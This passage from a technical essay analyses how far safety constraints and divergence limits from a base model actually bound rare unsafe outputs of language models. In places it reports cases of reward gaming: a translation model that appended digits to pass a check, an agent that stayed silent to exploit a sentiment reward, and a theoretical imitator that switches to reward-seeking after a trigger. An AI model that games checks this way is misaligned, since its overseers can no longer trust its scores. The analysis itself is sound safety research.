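How much the tilt helps depends on the base model. If the base model's average is above the ceiling and its only scores are 0 and 0.5, exactly 0.2% of the target's answers score 0.5, the most that Markov's inequality permits. If the base model already meets the ceiling, the tilt changes nothing. Suppose 0.04% of its answers score 1 and the rest score 0.0005. The average is about 0.0009, which is under the ceiling, so the target produces answers that score 1 just as often as the base model does. At a billion answers a day, that is 400,000 answers that score 1.

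### Rare events with very large harm

A scale that stops at 1 cannot separate a bad answer from a catastrophic one. Suppose the developer removes the upper limit and gives a catastrophe a harm of 1,000. If it happens once in a million answers, it adds

1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001

to the mean. An answer with a harm of 1 that occurs once in a thousand adds the same amount, so a ceiling of 0.001 accepts either. Markov's inequality still applies and limits events of harm 1,000 to one in a million. But this is 1,000 catastrophes a day at a billion answers, which no developer would call a success.

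The tilt does reduce such events first. Suppose the base model has both kinds of failure, with the catastrophe contributing 0.001 to the mean and answers of harm 1 contributing 0.0005. To bring the mean from 0.0015 down to 0.001, the closest distribution halves the probability of the catastrophe and leaves the minor failures almost unchanged. Removing probability from the catastrophe lowers the mean a thousand times as much as removing the same amount from the minor failures, so this meets the ceiling with the smallest change to the base model. Once the mean meets the ceiling, no further reduction is required, so 500 catastrophes a day remain.

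An indicator feature has the opposite problem, because it ignores severity. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) similarly object that rules that need only hold with high probability allow arbitrarily large violations as long as they are rare. Their method penalises the size of a violation as well as its frequency. The developer could also use several indicators, including one for catastrophes with a much lower ceiling. This bounds the rate of catastrophes, provided that the detector recognises them.

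### Outputs that the detector misses

So far we have assumed that the feature measures what it is supposed to measure. Now suppose that 1% of the base model's answers are unsafe, and that the detector flags 95% of those and never flags a safe one. The developer caps the rate of flagged answers at one in a million.

| Group | Base model | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and flagged | 0.95% | 0.0001% |
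| Unsafe and missed | 0.05% | 0.0505% |
| Safe | 99% | 99.9494% |

The tilt affects missed unsafe answers the same way it affects safe ones, so the true unsafe rate is about 0.05%, roughly 500 times the intended limit. At a billion answers a day, the developer's dashboard would show 1,000 failures, while users would receive 506,000. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would not reduce the number of missed answers.

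For any detector, the rate of unsafe answers is at most the rate of flagged answers plus the rate of unsafe answers that the detector misses. A moment constraint controls only the rate of flagged answers. False alarms do not weaken this bound.

Statisticians have a standard correction for an imperfect test. Call the share of unsafe answers that the detector flags its *sensitivity*, and the share of safe answers that it passes its *specificity*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship as

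flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this estimator for language-model judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a calibration set.

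The correction fails badly if the developer calibrates on the base model and applies the result to the target. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 100%, the corrected rate would be 0.0001%/0.95, or about 1.05 in a million, but the true rate is 480 times higher. The detector flags 95% of the base model's unsafe answers, but the tilt has removed nearly all of the unsafe answers it would flag, so the detector flags only 0.2% of the target's unsafe answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one calibration for several models requires assuming *judge invariance*, meaning that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. A constraint on the judge's own verdicts breaks that assumption by design. After training, the developer needs fresh human labels, mostly for answers that the detector passed.

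A sensitivity of 95% may also be too generous. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested language-model judges on agents that carry out transactions over several turns, and reports a recall (sensitivity) of about 0.2. With that sensitivity in our example, the same ceiling would reduce the unsafe rate only from 1% to 0.8%. The paper measured recall by pattern of failure, not by individual turn, so the 0.2 figure can't be carried over to other settings. It also makes the more general point that a reported failure rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without independent human data, because a judge that misses every failure would also report 0%.

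Two judges can differ widely in how safe they rate a model. Peng and colleagues used the same family of cost models to retrain Alpaca-7B with RePO and to test it, and those cost models rated 96% of its answers as safe. GPT-4 rated 72% as safe. The two tests used partly different prompts, so detector error may not explain the whole gap, but a developer who saw only the 96% would think the model much safer than GPT-4's ratings suggest.

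The tilt at least does not specifically favour outputs that the detector misjudges. Training for the feature with no penalty for departing from the base model can do much worse. In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) wanted a translation model to write numbers as digits, with "2" in place of "deux". Their check looked for the right digits anywhere in the translation. A model trained by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty learned to append all the digits to the end of every translation, which satisfied the check but ruined the text. The base model almost never writes such translations, so a target distribution close to it gives them very little probability.

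### Correlated features

Other constraints can raise the unsafe rate even when they are unrelated to safety. Suppose that 30% of the base model's answers are detailed and the developer requires 60%. The tilt doubles the probability of every detailed answer and multiplies the probability of every other answer by 4/7. The detailed answers include harmless ones, such as careful instructions for taking apart a drain trap, but also unsafe ones, such as careful instructions for making a dangerous mixture.

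If the developer has a perfect detector and a ceiling on flagged answers, the two constraints together keep the unsafe rate at its intended level. With the 95% detector, they do not. If every unsafe answer is detailed, applying both constraints still reduces flagged answers to one in a million, but missed unsafe answers rise from 0.05% to 0.103%. The true unsafe rate is therefore about double what it would be under the detector constraint alone, although the flagged rate is the same.

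The assumption that all unsafe answers are detailed is the worst case. If a share d of the missed unsafe answers is detailed, the requirement for more detail on its own multiplies their total probability by

2d + (4/7)(1 − d).

This equals 1 when d is 30%, the share of detailed answers overall. So asking for a property makes unsafe answers more common if the property is more frequent among unsafe answers than among all outputs, and less common if it is less frequent among them. For a small change in λ, the change in the unsafe rate is proportional to the covariance between the feature and membership of the unsafe set.

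The effect can be benign. Korbak and colleagues trained a code model to follow PEP8, the Python style guide, and found that more of its functions also compiled, although compilation was not a training target, because many PEP8 violations are also compilation errors. A developer who adds a constraint on detail, length or helpfulness could check beforehand whether it would make unsafe answers more or less common by comparing how often the property occurs in known unsafe answers and in ordinary ones. However, the unsafe answers that matter most are those the detector misses, and the developer has few examples of them.

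### Averages that hide bad prompts

Even with an error-free indicator, an average over prompts doesn't show whether the risk is concentrated on a few prompts or spread across all of them. For example, a model that always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others has an average unsafe rate of 0.01%, and so does a model that fails 0.01% of the time on every prompt.

Jones and colleagues define several measures that help tell such models apart. They start from a prompt's *elicitation probability*, which for unsafe outputs is the prompt's own unsafe rate.

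| Measure | One prompt in 10,000 always fails | Every prompt fails 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Chance of a failure in 10,000 randomly drawn prompts, one answer each | 63% | 63% |
| Share of prompts that fail more than half the time | 0.01% | 0% |
| Unsafe rate on the worst prompt | 100% | 0.01% |

The first two rows are identical and would remain so for any number of prompts. No test that draws prompts at random and takes one answer from each can tell the models apart. To do that, the developer has to sample the same prompt repeatedly. Jones and colleagues do this and find that much of the risk at deployment often comes from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

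The difference matters to the developer because the mix of prompts changes. If the bad prompt grows to 1% of traffic, the first model's average rises to 1%, while the second model's stays at 0.01%. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, raise this problem for image generators. They call the average over prompts *marginal safety* and consider it impractical to measure, mainly because adversaries can change the distribution of prompts after the developer finishes the model.

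Markov's inequality again gives a bound, this time on how many prompts can have a high unsafe rate. If the average over prompts is at most μ, then at most a fraction μ/r of prompts can have an unsafe rate of r or more. If μ is 0.01%, for example, at most one prompt in 1,000 can have an unsafe rate of 10% or more. A particular prompt that makes up a share τ of traffic can have an unsafe rate of at most μ/τ, which is no limit if τ is smaller than μ. A ceiling of 0.01% on the average therefore does not limit the unsafe rate of any prompt rarer than one in 10,000, and almost every specific wording that people type is rarer than that.

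Lowering μ helps only slowly, because it limits the unsafe rate of a prompt that appears once in a billion requests only if μ is below one in a billion. The exception is an average of exactly zero, which requires every prompt in the distribution to have a rate of zero.

### Setting the constraint for each prompt

The alternative is to require a low rate on each prompt separately. Pham and colleagues call the highest unsafe rate over a chosen set of prompts *conditional safety*, and point out that a low value doesn't guarantee a low rate on prompts outside the set. They showed this with a small model that draws handwritten digits. After retraining it to draw other digits when asked for a zero, they searched other inputs and still found some that produced zeros with high probability.

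Separate constraints also need separate multipliers. Hounie and colleagues give each training example its own multiplier, which grows while that example violates its limit. In their safety experiment, the model's probability of refusing had to be at least a set value for each harmful prompt and at most another value for each harmless one. On three tasks with small language models, the method shortened the tail of large violations and largely preserved performance. Prompts outside the training set have no multipliers, so protection on them depends on how well the training transfers.

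Some researchers doubt that enforcing safety on each prompt or sample is worth the difficulty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes tuning a multiplier for each prompt as tedious, and argues that enforcing safety on every sample would make the optimisation brittle because the single worst violation would dominate it. Although the title calls the method certifiable, it enforces safety only in expectation. The concern about optimisation is reasonable, but an average still doesn't show how the model behaves on individual prompts.

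A complete ban needs no multipliers, because its target is the base model restricted to acceptable outputs. Korbak and colleagues apply such a ban to each prompt in their conditional version of distributional control. Each prompt has its own target, which contains only outputs that pass a check for acceptability on that prompt. If the check makes no errors, the target's unsafe rate is zero on every prompt, so changing the mix of prompts cannot raise it. A prompt has a target as long as the base model sometimes gives an acceptable answer to it.

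When the detector is imperfect, the guarantee is weakest on the most dangerous prompts. If 99% of the base model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, the detector that catches 95% of unsafe answers flags 94.05% of all answers and misses 4.95%. The remaining 1% are safe. The ban removes the flagged answers and rescales the rest, so 4.95/5.95, or 83%, of the target's answers are still unsafe, although none of them is flagged. On a prompt where 1% of the base model's answers are unsafe, the same ban reduces the unsafe rate to 0.05%.

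The trained model has an even weaker guarantee. Korbak and colleagues cannot train a separate network for every prompt, so they fit a single network to all the targets by minimising its average divergence from them across prompts. This brings back the averaging that the separate targets had removed. If the network breaks the rule 99% of the time on some prompt, its divergence from that prompt's target is at least log 100, or 4.6 nats. But if that prompt has a probability of one in 10,000 in the training distribution, the failure can add as little as 0.00046 nats to the average that training minimises.

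In their experiments, the share of translations with the right digits rose from 0.6% to about 70%, and the share of Python functions that compile rose from around 40% to around 65%. These are large improvements with little damage to the models' other abilities, but the target in both cases was 100%. The figures are also averages over prompts, so a compliance rate of 70% could mean that the model has a 30% chance of failing on every sentence, or that it always succeeds on 70% of sentences and always fails on the rest.

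## How much protection closeness to the base model gives

A constraint on a detector's verdicts does nothing about unsafe outputs that the detector never flags. The target distribution also stays close to the base model, but closeness alone does not guarantee that such outputs stay rare. Suppose no feature measures an unsafe set U, and the base model produces an output in U once in a million draws. If all we know about a new model is that its KL divergence from the base model is at most 1 nat, it could produce outputs in U as often as 9.5% of the time.

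### What a KL budget allows

Let q be the base model's unsafe rate and r the new model's. The KL divergence splits into three parts:

KL(p, a) = d(r, q) + r KL(p within U, a within U) + (1 − r) KL(p outside U, a outside U),

where d(r, q) = r log( r/q ) + (1 − r) log( (1 − r)/(1 − q) ).

The first part is the two-outcome divergence that we calculated for the drain question. The other two measure how far the new model changes the proportions among unsafe outputs and among safe ones. Neither can be negative, so

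d(r, q) ≤ KL(p, a).

This is a case of the *data processing inequality*, by which sorting outputs into groups cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. A budget of K nats therefore limits r to values where d(r, q) ≤ K.

No better bound is possible from the same information, because a model can reach this one. It does so by multiplying the probability of every unsafe output by r/q and of every safe output by (1 − r)/(1 − q). This keeps the proportions within each group the same, so the whole budget goes to moving probability into U. With q at one in a million and r at 9.5%, the unsafe outputs contribute 0.095 × log(95,000), or 1.09 nats, and the safe ones contribute −0.09, for a total of 1 nat.

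| KL budget (nats) | Highest unsafe rate if the base rate is one in a million | Highest unsafe rate if the base rate is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.023% | 0.0096% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.079% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |

Making the base model a thousand times safer barely improves the guarantee. A slightly looser bound shows why:

r ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/q).

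The base rate enters only through its logarithm, which is 13.8 for one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion.

A divergence budget must be tiny to give real protection. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million event at most doubles in frequency, the developer would have to keep the divergence below 0.0000004 nats. The harmless change in greetings described in the first section produces a divergence of 0.37 nats, about a million times as much. If the budget applies only to the average over prompts, the guarantee is even weaker, because a rare prompt can have a large divergence while adding almost nothing to the average.

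Safety papers sometimes use a simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2). *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses it to bound the change in a model's harm. At a KL of 1 nat, the inequality allows a change of up to 71 percentage points. It is valid but, for rare events, even less informative than the two-outcome bound.

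### Divergences that penalise large density ratios

KL divergence is so lenient because it takes the logarithm of each density ratio before averaging. Raising an output's probability 95,000-fold counts as only 11.5, and the model pays that price only as often as it produces the output. The *Rényi divergence* of order α gives large ratios more weight:

D_α(p, a) = log( Σ a(x) ( p(x)/a(x) )^α ) / (α − 1).

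Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average density ratio under p, whereas KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio. As the order α falls towards 1, Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio.

The order-2 bound takes two steps. Drop the safe outputs from the sum, which can only make it smaller. What remains is smallest when every unsafe output has the same ratio, r/q, and then equals r²/q. So r²/q is at most exp(D₂), and

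r ≤ √( q exp(D₂) ).

With a base rate of one in a million and D₂ at 1 nat, the limit is 0.165%. If we keep the safe outputs in the sum, the exact maximum is 0.131%. The general formula for orders above 1 is

r ≤ ( q exp(D_α) )^((α − 1)/α).

If every density ratio is at most M, each unsafe output is at most M times as likely as under the base model. The same limit applies to their total probability, so r ≤ Mq. When q is one in a million, a cap of e (about 2.72, corresponding to 1 nat) limits r to 2.7 in a million. The next table converts these limits into unsafe outputs per billion.

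| Limit of 1 nat on | Base model produces 1,000 per billion | Base model produces 1 per billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 95 million | 59 million |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 1.6 million | 52,000 |
| Rényi divergence, order 4 | 67,000 | 376 |
| Log of the largest density ratio | 2,718 | 2.7 |

These bounds come from engineering and applied probability. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis studied how wrong a simplified model might be about a rare failure, such as a queue overflowing (*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, 2013). They found the standard inequality based on KL divergence unhelpful for rare events and proved one based on Rényi divergence that works for any event. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues extended this by choosing the Rényi order that gives the tightest bound (*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, 2018). Both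 papers divide the Rényi divergence by its order, so their formulas look different from the ones above. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) also recommends Rényi divergences for describing uncertainty about a distribution's tail.

Dupuis and colleagues also point out that their bound is uninformative when the KL divergence exceeds −log q, which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event. At that distance, all of a model's outputs could be unsafe, because conditioning the base model on U gives a KL divergence of exactly −log q.

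A limit of 1 nat on the Rényi divergence is stricter at higher orders because the divergence between two distributions never falls as the order rises. The stricter limits need not rule out most useful changes to common behaviours. If they did, comparing orders at the same limit would be unfair.

| Change to the base model | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Log of largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings rise from 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
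| Unsafe event rises from one in a million to 9.5% | 1.0 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

At higher orders, the divergence is slightly larger for the change in greetings and about ten times as large for the dangerous change. Suppose a developer changes only the greetings and wants to bound the probability of an unmeasured event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model. For the same changed model, the KL divergence alone gives a bound of 3.8%, the order-2 divergence gives 0.13%, and the largest density ratio gives 1.8 in a million.

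### The exact target and other models at the same distance

The greetings model is an exponential tilt, and its density ratios are small for a reason that applies to most targets. The density ratio is exp(λ·φ(x))/Z, so its largest value depends only on the multipliers and the range of the features. If every feature is bounded, the largest ratio is finite, and this bound also applies to outputs that no feature was designed to measure.

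In the biography example, raising the share of women to 50% made each biography of a woman 6.8 times as likely. Suppose one in a million of the base model's biographies reveals a private person's home address. Even if all of those are about women, the target reveals an address in at most 6.8 biographies per million. The target's KL divergence from the base model is 0.65 nats. Another model with the same divergence could reveal an address in 6.4% of biographies, more than 9,000 times as often as the target.

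A ceiling on an unsafe feature is milder still. In the drain example, it made missed dangers only 1% more common.

Requiring a rare property can make some outputs much more likely. Requiring the word "amazing" in every GPT-2 text makes each text that contains it about a thousand times as likely. Many modest requirements can together have the same effect. Suppose a developer raises the frequency of each of ten independent properties from 30% to 60%. An output with all ten properties becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. If every output in U has all ten, the probability of producing an output in U rises from one in a million to about 0.1%. Before training, the developer can use λ to calculate the largest factor by which any output's probability would increase and see whether it is acceptable.

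The trained model has no such cap, because a small KL divergence between the network and the target is compatible with large density ratios. Training often minimises KL(target, network), which penalises extra unsafe outputs especially weakly. If the target never produces an unsafe output and the network does so 1% of the time, this divergence can be as low as −log(0.99), or 0.01 nats. A KL(network, target) of 0.01 nats would allow an unsafe rate of 0.16% if the target's rate were one in a million. A cap on the network's own density ratios would need separate enforcement, as in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which can limit either the KL divergence or the largest density ratio relative to a safe model during generation.

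These bounds describe the worst model within a budget, and nothing in ordinary training specifically favours that model. KL penalties help in practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a model trained on an ordinary reward model performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the reward model was retrained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers, the penalty was unnecessary and slightly reduced performance. The penalty seems to compensate for errors in the reward, so how much it protects depends on the kind of errors.

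### Scores with heavy tails

A KL penalty gives no protection against some reward errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider base models whose scores have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. They prove that for any target average score and any limit on KL divergence above zero, some distribution reaches the target while staying within that limit of the base model.

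Their proof raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. It does this by multiplying the probabilities of all outputs above the threshold by one factor and those of all outputs below it by another. Since outputs above t each score at least t, they now contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence from the base model is roughly (c/t) log(1/P), where P is the base model's probability of exceeding t. If the base model's scores have a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

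For instance, suppose the base model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. Its average score is then 1.5. We set c to 10.

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | New average score | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.4 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.020 | 13.8 |
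| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

Every row raises the average about elevenfold, and each one costs less KL divergence than the row above.

This breaks the method for finding a target distribution. Suppose a developer requires an average score of 16. Distributions that meet the requirement can come arbitrarily close to the base model, but none is closest, because only the base model is at distance zero and its average is 1.5. The exponential tilt also fails, since the sum that defines Z is infinite for every positive λ.

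The failure occurs only when a developer raises the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. A ceiling on the average of a harm score that is never negative uses a negative λ, so each exponential factor is at most 1 and Z is finite. But the theorem also implies that if harm has a heavy tail under the base model, a model very close to it in KL divergence can have a far higher average harm.

"Catastrophic" refers to the reward's failure as a measure of quality, and the outputs need not be disastrous. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as true quality plus an error. If quality has a light tail and the error a heavy one, the reward can grow without limit while average quality stays near the base model's level, because almost all outputs are unchanged. But the outputs that exploit the error become much more common, going from one in a trillion to one in a thousand in the second row of the table.

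Light tails are more reassuring, because a bounded KL divergence then bounds the change in the average, and the change vanishes as the divergence does. If the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably violate independence. The weaker condition that the error averages zero at every level of quality isn't enough. In one of their examples, the reward is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones, so selecting the highest rewards mostly selects middling outputs whose errors inflate their reward.

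Text of limited length cannot strictly have a heavy-tailed score, because the set of possible outputs is finite, so there is a highest score. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if its scores become large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them well. Among the distributions that reach a required average score, one is still closest to the base model, but the developer may not want it if most of the increase in the average comes from a few extreme scores.

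To see whether real reward models have this problem, they tested two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards and Starling's rewards for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random tokens had light or heavy tails.

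Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama would produce it with a probability of only about exp(−1,340). A model that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and an average reward only about 0.02 higher, so exploiting it would be a poor use of the KL budget.

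This is good evidence that two reward models did not have an easily exploitable heavy tail, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The search also covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A developer can also prevent the problem by limiting the reward's range. Kwa and colleagues note that this has a drawback if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, since a trading system with clipped rewards would not distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

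### Training with a Rényi penalty

The last column of the heavy-tail table suggests a different remedy. As the KL divergence falls towards zero, the order-2 Rényi divergence rises, so a limit on the latter would exclude these distributions. If the scores have standard deviation σ under the base model, a short argument from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

increase in average score ≤ σ √( exp(D₂) − 1 ).

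In the example, σ is 0.87. With D₂ at 1 nat, the average can rise from 1.5 to at most 2.6, whereas limiting KL divergence to 1 nat puts no upper bound on the average.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, develop this idea for a broad family of tails. They also derive the distribution with the highest average reward within a Rényi budget. Unless the budget is large enough to put all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs, the solution is

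p(x) ∝ a(x) × max( r(x) − t, 0 )^(1/(α − 1)),

where r(x) is the reward and the budget determines the threshold t. At order 2, an output's weight grows in proportion to its reward above t. An output 100 points above the threshold gets 100 times the weight of one that is a single point above it. An exponential tilt with λ = 1 would multiply the weight by exp(99). The price of this gentler growth is that outputs below the threshold get no probability at all, so the method can remove ordinary answers that a KL-based target would keep.

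Their main guarantee is that, at a fixed Rényi budget, the average reward can exceed the base model's by only a finite amount. This limit is loose for small budgets because it includes a constant that does not vanish when the divergence is zero. It also applies only to the reward, so we still need the event bounds above to limit the unsafe rate. At order 2, those bounds allow an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model to reach 0.13% with a budget of 1 nat.

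Zhang and colleagues compared KL and Rényi penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on rewards from a small reward model. They raised the rewards to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept their signs, which gave the rewards heavier tails without changing the ranking of answers. They then scored the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. With a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed as the trained model moved away from the base model. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the scores rose and mostly levelled off.

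A second experiment used a less artificial source of extreme rewards. The researchers trained a model to find strings of tokens, often nonsensical, that a reward model rated highly. Under a KL penalty, the score from that reward model kept rising while the score from a separate reward model eventually fell. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the two scores tended to rise together and stabilise.

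These results favour the Rényi penalty, but the first experiment used the same penalty coefficient at every order. Since Rényi divergence grows with the order, some of the benefit may simply come from stronger restraint. Both experiments also used another reward model as the independent judge, so they did not measure how often the trained models produced unsafe answers.

The paper also analyses *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The chosen answer can be unsafe only if at least one of the n draws is unsafe, so the unsafe rate is at most n times the base model's rate. If the base model's rate is one in a million, the best-of-16 rate is at most 16 in a million, whatever reward is used. The KL divergence of best-of-16 from the base model is at most about 1.8 nats. An arbitrary model within the same KL limit could produce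 unsafe answers 16% of the time.

### A base model that imitates under uncertainty

So far we have taken the base model's unsafe rate as given. A base model is usually a network trained to predict human text, and developers may hope that a model that stays close to it will behave like the people who wrote that text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that it may not behave this way, because a network that imitates people has to give some probability to actions they would never take.

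Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions. Training a model to imitate people tends to make KL(people, imitator) small. Even if KL(new model, imitator) is also kept small, KL(new model, people) can still be large. Suppose people never take some action, and the imitator and the new model both take it one time in a thousand. Then KL(people, imitator) is 0.001 nats and KL(new model, imitator) is zero, but KL(new model, people) is infinite.

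The more worrying result concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, which predicts what people will do by averaging over every computable hypothesis about their behaviour, with more prior weight on simpler ones. For each hypothesis H, there is another that says "people act as in H until event E happens, and then maximise reward". Until E happens, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so more data cannot change their relative weights. If the second takes k more bits to describe, it keeps at least 2^(−k) times the first one's weight.

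A model trained for reward can therefore switch to the reward-seeking policy once E occurs. This adds at most about k bits of KL divergence in total, however long the policy then runs. The total is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. Simple events that have never happened before also take a very long time to run out. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. So collecting more human data barely raises the KL divergence that a developer could safely allow.

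No real language model is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student played by Mixtral. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a sentiment classifier. The design of the agent's network capped its KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

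The agent learned to say nothing as the teacher, because the student then tended to say nothing as well, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent used much of its allowed divergence from Mixtral at the start to establish this pattern. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing it added little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent established the pattern less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

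In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20 nats, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence instead of divergence per token. A seemingly strict limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 10 nats over a thousand tokens, which is enough to raise a behaviour's probability from one in a million to 76%.

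The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a trained agent can use a modest budget to switch a real base model into a simple pattern that the model would rarely produce unprompted. That pattern, a teacher staying silent, is not dangerous, and the researchers say they did not confirm the link between simplicity and maximum reward. They also infer that Mixtral overestimates the probability of silence because they judge that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would look like this, but they did not measure that rate. Ten nats would be a generous budget even if the base model imitated people perfectly.

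They propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps the hypotheses that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, there might be three plausible hypotheses about how a plumber answers the drain question.

| Answer | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Average | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a plunger | 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.50 |
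| Use a drain snake | 0.30 | 0.399 | 0.49 | 0.396 | 0.30 |
| Mix bleach with an acidic cleaner | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Ask a human for help | – | – | – | – | 0.20 |

The pessimistic probabilities add up to only 0.80, and the imitator asks for help the rest of the time. If the true description of the plumber is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator gives no answer more probability than the plumber would. So a model within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is within the same budget of the plumber. If the plumber would never recommend the mixture, the new model never does either, because any chance of its doing so would make the divergence infinite.

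That last property is why Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so a limit of 0.1 would let an event that is impossible under the base model reach a probability of 10%.

The pessimistic imitator has considerable drawbacks. Nobody knows how to compute it for a real language model, so it has not been tested experimentally. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophes are possible, because it could miss a relevant hypothesis. The system also needs a person available to answer its requests. These become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum, but this result gives no timescale. A model that stays close to human behaviour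 may also lose some of the benefit of exceeding human ability.

Even if the base model imitated people perfectly, staying close to it would fully protect only against things that people never do. Suppose the base model perfectly imitates a plumber who recommends a dangerous mixture once in a million answers. A model whose KL divergence from that base model is at most 1 nat can still recommend the mixture in 9.5% of its answers.

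## Constraining the worst outcomes instead of the average

A limit on average harm can still allow rare, severely harmful answers, and a KL budget doesn't measure harm. Several training methods therefore target the most harmful answers directly. They build on *Safe RLHF*, which Dai and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024.

### From every answer to the average

Reinforcement learning from human feedback often uses one reward for both helpfulness and safety. Safe RLHF separates them. People compare pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model r(x), and the harmfulness comparisons train a cost model c(x), which gives unsafe answers a cost above zero. Training then looks for the model p that maximises

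E r(x) − β KL(p, a), subject to E c(x) ≤ 0.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, first write the constraint as c(x) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer that the model can give. They say this is hard to solve with a neural network because it covers every possible response, so they limit the expected cost instead, as Safe RLHF and many other methods do.

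As with any complete ban, the target is simple to define as the reward-tilted base model restricted to answers with a cost of at most zero, but it is hard to fit a network that gives no probability to any other answer.

Safe RLHF enforces a limit on the average cost by training on the combined reward r(x) − λc(x) and adjusting the multiplier λ during training. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which gives cost more weight, and falls when the average is below it, though never below zero. For a fixed λ, the optimum is again an exponential tilt, with reward and cost as its two features. Safe RLHF therefore has the weaknesses of any constraint on a mean, including the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds its limit. If the penalty is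 large enough relative to the range of the reward, the average cost at the optimum exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen margin.

### The average cost of the worst answers

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the mean when α is 100% and approaches the highest cost of any answer the model can give as α falls towards zero. Changing α therefore moves a limit on CVaR between Safe RLHF's limit on the average cost and the rule that limits the cost of every answer.

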